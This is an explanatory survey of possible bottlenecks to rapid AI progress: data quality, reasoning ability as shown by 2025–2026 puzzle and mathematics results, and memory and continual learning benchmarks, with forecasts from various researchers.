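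Until now, developers have improved data quality mostly by drawing on what people already know. They filter out bad text, pay experts for demonstrations and build RL environments from software that people wrote. Forethought describes this as rising towards a "human-quality ceiling". Above the ceiling, there is no human material left to collect, so AI will have to use scarce compute to create better examples than any that exist. Forethought expects progress to become harder at that point but not to stop, because experts can already set tasks that they can't solve themselves but whose answers they can check.

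The paper calls the other obstacle the "paradigm tax". Today's models understand current methods because people have written millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs that use them. When AI invents a new technique, the only material about it may be a few AI-written papers. A model with weak sample efficiency would learn little from those, so the first AI to match human researchers could fall behind them again on its own inventions. The AI could write a large and varied body of material about each new technique, but that takes time and compute.

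### Would progress still accelerate?

Forethought concludes that these obstacles would slow an intelligence explosion without stopping it from accelerating, and would be surprised if they more than doubled its length. In its example, AI takes four months to go from human-level to somewhat superhuman, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If each step took 50% longer, the first would take six months and the second a month and a half, which is still a quarter as long.

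The conclusion depends on the handicap staying about the same from step to step. The next table adds a third step to Forethought's example and lets the handicap grow.

| Months for each step | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Every step takes 50% longer | 6 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| The handicap triples with each step | 6 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| The handicap grows fivefold with each step | 6 | 7.5 | 9.4 |

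In this example, progress accelerates as long as the handicap grows less than fourfold per step, which leaves a wide margin. The margin is narrower when the underlying acceleration is weaker. If each step would take three quarters as long as the one before without the handicap, a handicap that grows by a third per step cancels the acceleration.

The handicap might grow. Above the human level, people can't easily tell whether a training example is better or only looks better, and this may get harder as AI advances. Each new technique also makes more of the human-written material out of date. Forethought, however, expects the paradigm tax to shrink and eventually disappear as learning methods improve. It also suggests that the quality problem may already have been slowing progress gradually as developers approached the ceiling, in which case there would be less drag above the ceiling than below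 it.

One reader commented under the essay that an accelerating explosion may be impossible until AI has roughly human sample efficiency, because good research judgement has to keep up with a changing field and a slow learner can't do that. If so, Forethought's calculation would apply only after AI reaches that threshold.

Forethought itself says that some improvements in algorithms pay off only in larger training runs, with more compute and more data, and that this could block the acceleration. It classes this as a compute bottleneck because the supply of chips hardly grows during such an explosion.

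A forecaster who accepts the whole argument still has to estimate when the first phase will end. If a shortage of research data delays human-level AI research by three years, it hardly matters whether the intelligence explosion afterwards lasts five months or ten.

### The sceptics' case

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, told Transformer that the need for data would slow an intelligence explosion because AI research draws on many skills that people learn from experience. These skills include running huge computer clusters and coordinating dozens of projects. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads, and some of it depends on studies that nobody has done yet, so AI systems couldn't learn it from existing data even with better sample efficiency.

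Reed's example is the chip manufacturer TSMC. He thinks that even if every employee wore a camera and narrated the job, it would take months to gather enough data to begin, the first attempt to use the recordings would fail, and learning to use them properly would take longer still. He expects such delays to lengthen the takeoff by several years. He also doubts that automated researchers would be especially good at finding whole new approaches, an ability that Forethought's reply depends on.

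The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, co-author of the study of pretraining data, expects AI to need enormous numbers of expert demonstrations in every field. Other sceptics argue that models can't produce realistic data about messy environments until they have learned from such data. Driving gives some support to both sides. Self-driving cars have taken decades to develop, partly because safety limits how fast they can practise on real roads. But a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, which shows that a learner can manage with very little driving data.

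Companies may also refuse to share their data. Forethought thinks most would eventually sell, because AI trained on their data would be worth more than the data is to them, but it gives an example in which they don't. Three firms each earn $1 a year. If all three sold their data to an AI company, the industry would earn $9. If only two sold, it would earn $5, and the third firm could demand $4 of that because its data would then be scarce. An equal share of the $9 is only $3, so each firm does better by waiting for the others to sell.

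According to Transformer, both camps agree that AI needs new discoveries. Those who expect a fast explosion think automated researchers would make them within months, while sceptics think it could take five years, twenty or longer. A measured trend in sample efficiency would help to settle this, but Forethought says it is unclear how much more sample-efficient language model training has become.

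## Reasoning as the possible bottleneck

Until 2025, many researchers thought language models only imitated reasoning, drawing on the many worked examples they had absorbed. On this view, more data would help little, and progress would level off until someone invented a different kind of system.

### The evidence that models could not reason

The best-known experiments are in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), for which Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple altered grade-school word problems. In one problem, someone picks kiwis over three days, five of them smaller than average, and the model has to find the total. Several models subtracted the five smaller kiwis. Irrelevant remarks like this cut some models' scores by as much as 65%.

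*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models that reason at length before answering. It used four puzzles that could be made harder step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles that minimum while the rules stay the same.

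On the easiest versions of the puzzles, models did about as well without long reasoning as with it. Reasoning helped a lot on harder versions, but beyond a certain size every model failed almost completely. In the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, which takes 1,023 moves, success was close to zero. Giving the model the solution procedure did not help, although following a procedure should be easier than finding one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about five in a river-crossing puzzle whose small version needs 11. The paper suggests that the river puzzle is rarer on the web, which would fit a system that relies on remembered examples.

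Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). He pointed out that some of the larger river puzzles have no solution, and that the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles needed more text than the models could write. When he asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, models did well even with 15 disks. But the program is a textbook exercise that a model could have memorised, which weakens this part of his reply.

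A model's success rate can also collapse suddenly without any change in how well it reasons. If it gets each move right 99.9% of the time, it will solve the eight-disk puzzle in 77% of attempts, the ten-disk puzzle in 36% and the twelve-disk puzzle in under 2%. People also make slips when they write out thousands of moves by hand. Neither point explains why there were only five correct moves in the small river puzzle.

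### How reasoning models work

A language model writes one token at a time and computes each one through a fixed number of layers. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a 2025 essay by the programmer Lunt, uses this limit to argue for a plateau in AI progress. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so it cannot finish a calculation that needs more than 96 steps before it writes the next token, unless it has memorised the answer. Lunt's example is the Collatz process, which halves a number if it is even and otherwise triples it and adds one. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps to reach 1.

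A chain of thought gets around the limit. If the model writes down each intermediate number, it runs all its layers again for every token, and the text stores the results so far. The longest calculation it can do then depends on how much it can write.

Developers train this ability with RL. They give the model a problem with a known answer and let it write many attempts. A program checks only the final answers, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. Models learn to write more, check their work and drop failing approaches, because attempts with those habits reach the right answer more often. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained one model this way in 2025 without showing it any human solutions, and its score on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%.

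Lunt called chain of thought a hack. He compared a model to a person who has to stop every ten seconds, write one word and then forget everything else. This comparison overstates the loss, because a model can still use the internal results it computed for earlier tokens as well as the words. He argued more broadly that models are good only at "shallow" thinking, meaning recall and orderly steps, and bad at the "deep" thinking that connects distant ideas. He predicted that AI would produce no important scientific breakthroughs through the end of 2027, except by accident.

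### What AI solved in 2026

ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning about new problems fairly directly, because players have to discover each game's rules and goal without instructions. The leading models scored under 1% in March 2026, although people could solve every game. In November ARC Prize verified a score of 70.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Companies can train on similar games, which may account for some of the rise, but the rise is still hard to reconcile with a fixed cap on reasoning.

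AI progressed just as fast in mathematics. Patel (2026) recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that in 2023 a leading model could not reliably add four-digit numbers. Early in 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, was a good guide to what the best models could do. That September an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. It took 88 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026).

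On 6 October OpenAI published results on 372 open problems. Its model had tried about 4,000, using three hours of computation on average for each problem it solved. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, most attempts used a single prompt, which told the model to resolve the problem even if it was open. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the release settles 63% of the 372 completely and another 27% in special cases.

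On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are spread out. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers within a day. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala had used this problem as an example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict. A week before the proof came, forecasters still expected it in 2035, according to a comment by Yudkowsky reproduced in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

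djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 fell in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four.

One objection to such counts is that AI may have solved the famous problems that happened to suit it, and OpenAI's model did fail on about nine problems in ten. But people had named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign more often than any other result before AI solved it, so it was not added to the list in hindsight.

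### Does AI mainly find counterexamples?

A machine can find a counterexample, a single case that disproves a general statement, by trying an enormous number of cases, so a long run of them would show persistence more than understanding. AI's best results in the middle of 2026 fit this description. In May an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős, and in July Anthropic's Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 claim about when certain functions can be run backwards. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg, quoted in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, said the second result "tells us essentially nothing", because there are a great many polynomials and machines are good at checking them. In November Patel still thought AI's progress leaned towards work of this kind.

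The published counts are evidence against his view. Leech and colleagues classify only 78 of the 372 October results, or 21%, as counterexamples. djbinder found that among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of people's results over the past decade.

These are shares of the model's successes, so they don't show its success rate on each kind of problem. If most of the 4,000 statements were true, the model could have been far better at the false ones and still have produced mostly proofs. OpenAI has not released data on the problems its model could not solve, as Hindustan Times notes. Data on those roughly 3,600 failures would show the success rate on each kind, and would probably be the best evidence of what AI reasoning still lacks.

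Patel was also contrasting counterexamples with new theories, which the counts do not measure at all.

### Known tricks and new ideas

In February 2026 Martin Hairer, who won the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, said he had seen no plausible example of a language model "coming up with a genuinely new idea and/or concept" (The Indian Express, *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test*, 2026). Lauren Williams similarly thought AI was not so good at creative leaps, or at problems far outside the kinds that people had already solved (Harvard Gazette, *When you do the math, humans still rule*, 2026).

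The October results give some support to both sides. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), has a favourite trick of replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field. He found the trick, and two papers that built on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The idea was his, but the model found other problems where it would work, and Sauer called the solutions deeply creative.

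Amnon Shashua goes further in Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence*, saying that a human mathematician would never have thought to use the tools Claude chose for Valiant's conjecture, a 1979 claim about the limits of computation. He runs an AI start-up that works on similar problems, so he is not a neutral source.

Alpöge's account of the Riemann proof is more detailed. He thought of combining two quite different arguments that worked together in a simplified setting, and he found the corresponding setting for the real problem. After that, Claude "far outpaced" him. An older proof of a related result relies on multiplicity, roughly the number of times a root counts, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Claude proposed to imitate it with a chain of transformations between highly symmetric functions, and worked out that the chain's length had to be about the square root of the number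 of terms in the sum. Alpöge says there were tens of such steps.

If that is accurate, the strict version of Hairer's statement is no longer true. A person still chose the problem and the starting point. In March, Tao said that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked. Alpöge's description sounds more like a connection, which is also what many celebrated human proofs are.

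### Asking the question

In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (August 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord accepts that AI is learning to prove things and asks what is left. Machines took over arithmetic in the twentieth century and most routine algebra in the past forty years, and mathematicians moved on to more interesting work. Ord ranks proof below finding the right question and opening a new field with new concepts.

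He argues that there are too many possible questions to work through one by one. There are more possible one-line mathematical statements than particles in the observable universe, so even a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would not reach the interesting ones before the stars burned out. It would need some way to go to them directly, which mathematicians evidently have.

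Ord also quantifies how much asking the question contributes. A yes-or-no question contains all the information in its answer except one bit, so whoever first asked whether the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function all lie on one line supplied everything but the "yes". This measure leaves out the proof, which took 167 years.

Ord considers new fields even more important, because they let people ask questions that nobody could express before. Nobody thought of the main ideas of curved and higher-dimensional geometry until two thousand years after Euclid, even though they needed no advanced mathematics and someone could have explained them to him in an afternoon with drawings in the sand.

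He finds very little evidence "either way" on whether AI can do any of this, and adds that it may learn to very soon. He has doubts because RL needs a score, and nobody has a good automatic way to score the quality of a question. It is hard to see how a model would learn this skill except as a by-product of pretraining or of learning to prove things.

The ability to ask good questions might come, at least in part, with the ability to prove theorems. A long proof depends on many intermediate statements, which the prover has to pick from the same enormous space. Choosing a useful one is a small version of asking a good question, except that the prover has a target and finds out whether the statement helped.

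The 2026 counts cannot settle this, just as they cannot settle Hassabis's doubts about originality, because people wrote the questions. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), for instance, uses existing problem lists, such as David Hilbert's, Stephen Smale's and Ben Green's. It concludes that discovery in mathematics has probably sped up but that the speed-up is hard to benchmark.

Some mathematicians already think the supply of questions is a problem. In a passage that Willison (2026) reposted in September, Tao warned that people are mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* explains why they might run out. Until now, mathematicians have come up with new conjectures while struggling with old ones, so if machines settle the old ones quickly, there may be fewer new ones. Twenty-eight Fields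 medallists gave a similar warning in an open letter that more than 8,000 colleagues have signed.

Patel draws the opposite conclusion from Ord's point. AI solved a million-dollar problem without being able to ask powerful questions, so he thinks that ability may matter less than it seems, especially in AI research, where companies want methods that work and care little for theory. How much judgement such research takes is also disputed. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away, but he now expects it by 2030, largely because of AI's results in mathematics.

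### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues describe a deeper version of the worry, from their coauthor Alexander Lerchner. Today's models learn from text written by people who had already turned the world into concepts. Lerchner argues that computation alone cannot produce new basic concepts, because connecting physical reality with symbols takes an agent with experience of the world. If he is right, a model could recombine human concepts with great speed and a huge memory but never add to them.

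An example is a hypothetical model trained on as much text as today's models, but only on what people knew before Newton. According to the DeepMind paper, such a model would be highly unlikely to reach general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the theories of gravitation and electromagnetism. Hassabis's proposed test with the science of 1901 is a less extreme version of the same idea.

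The comparison is a little unfair because no single person went from pre-Newtonian knowledge to relativity either. A scientific community with telescopes and laboratories took more than two centuries to do it. A model without instruments or colleagues might fail for lack of them, even if it could form the necessary concepts. AlphaZero's success at chess also suggests that a machine can find useful patterns nobody taught it, although AlphaZero had exact rules and a perfect simulator.

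If the barrier is real, growth in intelligence after AGI could slow to the pace of experiments. New concepts would have to be tested in the physical world, and faster computers do not speed up chemical reactions or living cells. Genewein and colleagues think that interactive learning might remove the barrier.

Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, reaches a similar conclusion about speed without any theory of concepts. In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, published in The Korea Times, he argues that AI is strong where feedback is quick and clear, as in code and mathematics, and weak where it is slow, as in curing cancer. He borrows Amodei's example of particle physicists, who have plenty of theories but lack the accelerator data to choose between them, so that field is not short of concepts. Defector mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens and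 failed to produce a realistic quantum theory of gravity. That failure is consistent with either explanation.

### A claim that keeps moving

In eighteen months the thing that AI supposedly could not do has changed several times.

| Date | Who | What AI could not do, or had not shown | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Apple's researchers | Solve puzzles beyond a certain complexity | Models write proofs of over 100 pages |
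| 2025 | Lunt | Make important breakthroughs before 2028, except by accident | Wrong, a year early |
| February 2026 | Williams | Solve problems far from those already solved | Probably overtaken |
| February 2026 | Hairer | Have a genuinely new idea | Disputed |
| August 2026 | Ord | Ask powerful questions or found new fields | Little evidence either way |

These are different people, and none of them changed their own claim. It can also be reasonable for doubt to move to whatever the evidence has not yet tested. For example, at the start of 2026 a forecaster might have given a 30% chance that AI could not solve hard problems, a 30% chance that it could solve them but never pose good ones, and a 40% chance of neither limit. The year's results rule out the first possibility and do not test the second, so she should raise the second to 43%. Her total for some limit on reasoning still falls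 from 60% to 43%, so a sceptic whose total never falls is not updating in this way.

Ord's version is testable. If AI learns what a program can score, it should improve quickly at proofs and lag at posing questions, which is roughly the pattern in 2026. Lerchner's version is harder to test because a critic can describe almost any new concept as a recombination of old ones. Demski had the same complaint about "creativity".

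One theme of Patel's interview with Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, is that it can take a century to find out whether an idea was a conceptual breakthrough. Forecasters need a quicker sign, and they could watch whether mathematicians, who are free to choose their problems, start working on questions that an AI posed. Because so many of the old problems have been solved, this could show up within a year or two.

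## Memory and continued learning as the possible bottleneck

Most of the mathematical results of 2026 came from runs of hours or days, so the models did not need to remember anything from the month before. But in most jobs, an employee's value after a year lies largely in what she has learned on the job. AI models hardly improve with use, which is why *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 zero for long-term memory storage.

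### Where a model can keep what it learns

A model can hold information in its weights, in its context window or in notes outside the model.

A model's weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit of the network influences the others. Training adjusts them, and they hold everything the model learns from it, such as French grammar. Developers freeze the weights before release, so they don't change when a user points out a mistake. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* gives a reason for freezing them. If every user's feedback changed the model, malicious users could teach it to be racist, and even well-meaning ones would probably make it lose much of what it had learned.

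Researchers call that loss catastrophic forgetting, and they first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. It happens because a network uses the same weights for many things. Suppose a network with two weights outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at zero. In task A the inputs are 1 and 1, and the right output is 2. Training raises both weights equally, to 1 and 1. In task B the inputs are 1 and 0, and the right output is 3. Training now changes only w₁, because w₂ is multiplied by zero, and ends with weights of 3 and 1. The network has learned task B, but on task A it now gives 4 instead of 2. Weights of 3 and −1 would get both tasks right, and training would reach them if it alternated between the tasks.

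Developers of large models can also mix old data with new. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* calls this replay and lists two other remedies: limiting changes to the weights that matter most for earlier skills, and adding capacity for new ones. A popular way to add capacity is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of extra weights on top of a frozen model. It takes little compute, but Transformer reports that it only works for small updates, not larger changes of skill.

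The context window has the opposite strengths. A model can pick up a new notation or house style from a few examples in the window, without training, but it loses this when the session ends. If the window fills up before then, software replaces the history with a summary that leaves out some of the details.

Notes stored outside the model last as long as somebody keeps them. Chatbots store facts about their users in a database, and coding agents reread a file of instructions at the start of each session. But notes only help if someone wrote down the relevant knowledge and the software finds it at the right moment. Some knowledge is hard to write down. For example, an experienced nurse who can tell that a patient is about to get worse may be unable to explain in writing how she knows.

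### A year of work in tokens

Suppose an employee takes in 50,000 tokens of relevant experience each working day, about four hours of continuous talk. A year of 250 working days comes to 12.5 million tokens. Early in 2026, several companies offered context windows of 1 to 2 million tokens, according to Transformer. The largest would be full after 40 working days, and a year's experience would fill more than six of them.

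The figure of 50,000 tokens a day is a guess, and the conclusion changes with it. At 10,000 tokens a day, a year comes to 2.5 million tokens, which nearly fits. A job that involves watching a screen or a machine could produce far more than 50,000 a day.

Models also can't always use a long context window well. In one Epoch AI benchmark, a model plays the same game ten times. Once the software summarises the history, the model can keep specific information only in its notes. Epoch AI triggers the summary at 250,000 tokens, because only Anthropic's Claude Fable models did significantly better with more. At the assumed rate, 250,000 tokens is one working week.

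Optimists suggest that context windows might get longer, an idea discussed in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a 2026 essay by Dwarkesh Patel published by Dwarkesh Podcast. Employers often say that a new hire is not worth her salary for the first six months, so perhaps a model could keep six months of work in its window. On the figures above, that would take about 6.25 million tokens, or just over three windows of 2 million. Meta had already advertised a 10-million-token window for Llama 4 Scout in April 2025, which would be enough if the model could use all of it well.

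Patel also thinks a longer context window is the wrong kind of memory. The stored history grows with everything the model learns, whereas people compress their experience, which helps them generalise. A lesson in one user's window also doesn't reach any other copy of the model. He estimates that AI companies use 30% to 50% of their compute to serve users, and hardly any of that work improves the models.

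### Patel's argument in June 2025

Patel (2025) makes the best-known case for memory as the main bottleneck in an essay on his Dwarkesh Podcast site. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours building small tools with language models to tidy up transcripts, pick clips for social media and co-write essays. These short language tasks should suit the models, but he rated the results five out of ten. It bothered him more that the rating never rose. He could keep rewriting the instructions, but this brought nothing like the improvement he saw in his human editors, who noticed small things for themselves and thought about what his audience liked.

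He compared this to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student tries once, makes a mistake and goes home. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play a Charlie Parker solo without ever having practised. No student would learn to play this way, however good the notes were.

Patel acknowledged that models learn within a session. When he rewrote their bad paragraphs himself, they started making good suggestions after about four paragraphs. But they lost that understanding by the next session, and summaries did not preserve it. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, would often undo an improvement that he and the agent had worked hard to find, because the summary left out the reason for it.

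In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel argued that training a model separately for each skill would not be enough. A biologist had told him that part of her job was to look at slides and decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher at the same dinner said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel objected that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, so nobody would find it worth building a training pipeline for one laboratory's dots, and that a job consists of hundreds of such tasks that change from day to day.

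In June he concluded that if AI progress stopped that day, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him that white-collar tasks would be automated within five years even if progress stalled. Patel gave two dates at which he would take an even bet:

- 2028 for AI that can do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts, as well as a competent manager could in a week.
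- 2032 for AI that learns on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar work. His example was an AI video editor that understands his channel after six months as well as a human editor would.

These dates look cautious, but they come with a prediction of rapid progress once models can learn continually. Copies of a model can pool what they learn, so a model that learned on the job would in effect be learning every job at once. Patel thought it might quickly become a superintelligence without any further improvement in algorithms.

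### How hard is the missing piece?

Sutskever, who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel on the podcast that November, according to Transformer. Amodei had taken the other side in August, when he said Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was another problem "that is not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas went further and predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

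Khoja and Hiscott sort advances in AI into ordinary engineering, "standard breakthroughs" on the scale of the first reasoning models, and rare paradigm shifts such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. They expect ordinary engineering to close every gap between GPT-5 and a full score on *A Definition of AGI* except memory storage, for which they think one standard breakthrough may be enough. Patel points out that the method behind reasoning models looks simple in hindsight, yet the first one came about two years after the launch of GPT-4. A similar wait from October 2025 would end in late 2027, a little before Khoja's median.

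| Who | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | June 2025 | Even odds by 2032 of AI that learns on the job like a person |
| A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress | June 2025 | Even odds by the end of 2028 |
| Khoja | October 2025 | 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030 for a score above 95% on *A Definition of AGI* |
| Patel | December 2025 | A partial version in 2026, with human level perhaps 5 to 10 years further on |
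| Douglas | By January 2026 | A satisfying solution in 2026 |

Some of this disagreement is about what counts as a solution. Patel expects continual learning to arrive gradually, as in-context learning did. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that in-context learning was possible, and companies are still improving it.

Other researchers doubt that a solution is necessary. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks companies only need to keep scaling up today's systems to get something indistinguishable from the way people learn. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (thezvi, 2026) reports that Amodei places learning in the context window somewhere between human short-term and long-term learning. Thezvi adds a practical objection, that companies replace their models every couple of months and it is unclear what would happen to anything a model had learned on the fly.

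Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied under the June essay that something other than learning on the job limited models on most useful tasks. In software, models could not match a person given three hours, and he blamed poor planning or confusion. Events have mostly supported him on this, as METR's time horizons kept growing quickly without any model that learned from its users. But Patel considered software an exception, because so much of the knowledge it requires is already text.

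### Memory and sample efficiency

Memory, which determines whether an AI keeps what it learns, is easy to confuse with sample efficiency, which determines how much experience it needs to learn it. Suppose an AI remembers everything but needs a thousand times as much experience as a person to learn something. After 250 working days, it will have learned what a person learns in a quarter of a day. An AI that learns as fast as a person but forgets everything each night will still be a beginner after 250 days.

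Many copies can make up for poor sample efficiency if the memory is good. If 10,000 copies of the slow learner each work for 250 days and pool their experience, they have 2.5 million days in total. At a thousandth of human efficiency, that is worth 2,500 days, or ten years of one person's work. A reader of Patel's December essay made this argument with similar numbers, but added that nobody can send a thousand copies to fight a thousand wars. Extra copies also don't help with learning one employer's preferences if only one copy works for him. Patel expects diminishing returns too, because the millionth AI consultant will rarely see anything the others missed.

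Today's models learn slowly in training, from huge amounts of data, and keep what they learn in their weights. Within the context window, they often learn a new pattern from a handful of examples, as a person does, but they lose it when the context ends. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He was mainly criticizing their sample efficiency, which better notes would not improve.

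Greenblatt thinks people and models differ only in degree in how they learn from experience. People notice when something went well or badly and adjust, which he considers similar to an RL update. He says models judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each attempt, but are improving at both. He expects models either to stay less sample-efficient than people or to use much more computation on each experience. A human lifetime takes perhaps 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and training runs will soon use 10²⁷, or about 3,300 lifetimes' worth. If a model could learn as efficiently as a person with the same computation, one such run would make it vastly superhuman, which he doubts will happen.

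### What memory experiments have found

Early tests of machine memory mostly checked recall. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) describes MemoryBench, for example, as a test of how faithfully a system remembers a long history of conversations. Getting better at a job is different from recall, and MemRL, a system published in 2026, comes closer to it. MemRL keeps the model's weights fixed and learns from feedback which stored experiences are worth retrieving. On all four benchmarks its developers used, it beat the same model with ordinary retrieval and the same model with no memory.

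Asawa and colleagues built their benchmark to measure how much a system improves as it works. It covers six kinds of work, including software, disease forecasting and poker. The problems in each share a hidden structure that a system can discover only by working on them. In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure labels, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores more for using fewer. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

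Each system runs once with its past experience and once without, and the researchers compare the two:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (best possible score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 25%, because it gained 15 of the 60 points still available. A strong model that learns nothing from experience has a gain of zero.

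| How the system remembers | Model | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context window | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Code, which summarises long histories | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $39 |
| Mem0, which retrieves the ten most relevant memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18 |
| Whole history in the context window | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18 |
| Notepad that the model updates itself | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $32 |
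| ACE, which keeps a playbook of lessons | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $63 |
| Notepad that the model updates itself | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14 |

The simplest method gave the best result, and Asawa and colleagues conclude that special memory systems do not solve the problem. But the margins of error are too wide to rank the top few results, and Mem0 did as well as plain history with the same model. The notepad and the playbook clearly did worse with GPT-5.4. A more capable model did not learn better either, since Claude Opus 4.7 with its whole history gained only 19.5%. The systems learned almost nothing from the disease studies, where false correlations seem to have misled them. Systems often settled on a wrong belief early and kept it despite feedback.

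The test favours plain history because its sequences are short. Each has only tens of problems (90 in the longest that the paper describes in detail), which makes a far shorter history than a year in a job would. Once a history outgrows the context window, a system has to choose what to keep, and two other results show how this goes wrong.

In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026), agents repaired code over 12 rounds and saved useful instructions as they went. Instructions learned from one type of repair often hurt performance on another. Giving each type its own memory raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816, with everything else unchanged. In 27 further runs with tasks in random order, separate memories beat a shared memory by 0.063 and a memory that was never updated by 0.055, so the shared memory did slightly worse than never updating.

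An agent can make its memory worse by rewriting its notes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which a language model repeatedly consolidated its own notes. The notes helped at first, then helped less, and finally left the agent worse off than with no memory. The damage grew with the amount of rewriting, and no single bad note caused it. Models that train on their own output lose rare facts in a similar way. Moving memory out of the weights therefore does not eliminate forgetting, because interference between tasks and gradual loss of detail also occur in notes.

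### What deployed systems could do by late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, companies had built systems around their frozen models that let agents save notes and reusable procedures, choose what to keep, and search it later. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), published in October, tests such systems on realistic office work. Each of its 120 tasks is a series of five assignments in one job, and the agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next. The weights stay fixed, but the agent carries its notes and skills between assignments. In one task, an agent compares an old chip design with a newer version, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, proves to a security architect that they work, and writes a list of known faults for customers.

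The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, completed 47.7% of the 600 assignments, but it finished all five assignments in only 23.3% of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 33.2% of the assignments. Giving systems feedback on a failed attempt and a second try added about five percentage points for the typical system.

These scores understate how well agents do on each assignment, because an agent that fails one also loses all the later ones. If the best system was equally likely to pass every assignment it reached, its score implies a pass rate of about 76%. An assignment has about 27 requirements on average, and the agent fails if it misses one, so it may have been meeting about 99% of them. At a steady 76%, it would finish all five assignments about a quarter of the time, which is close to what happened. The results show no sign that experience made the later assignments easier for it, but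 the designers also made them harder, so the two effects may have cancelled out. A completion rate alone can't separate these effects, which requires a comparison with and without experience, like the one Asawa and colleagues made.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), also from October, states that agents "cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments". That is hard to reconcile with Douglas's prediction for 2026, unless a fairly modest version of continual learning would fulfill it. It fits Patel's December 2025 forecast better. Patel's example is also much the same as his original one. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) wrote in November that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, "but it can't be my video editor". However, he now expects superintelligence by 2030, so he no longer thinks that continual learning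 has to come first.

### Do the pieces only need joining?

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a 2026 essay, makes the optimistic case that models have superhuman knowledge in their weights and superhuman working memory in their context windows, and lack only a way to move information between the two. If researchers are close to finding one, AGI may be closer than most people assume.

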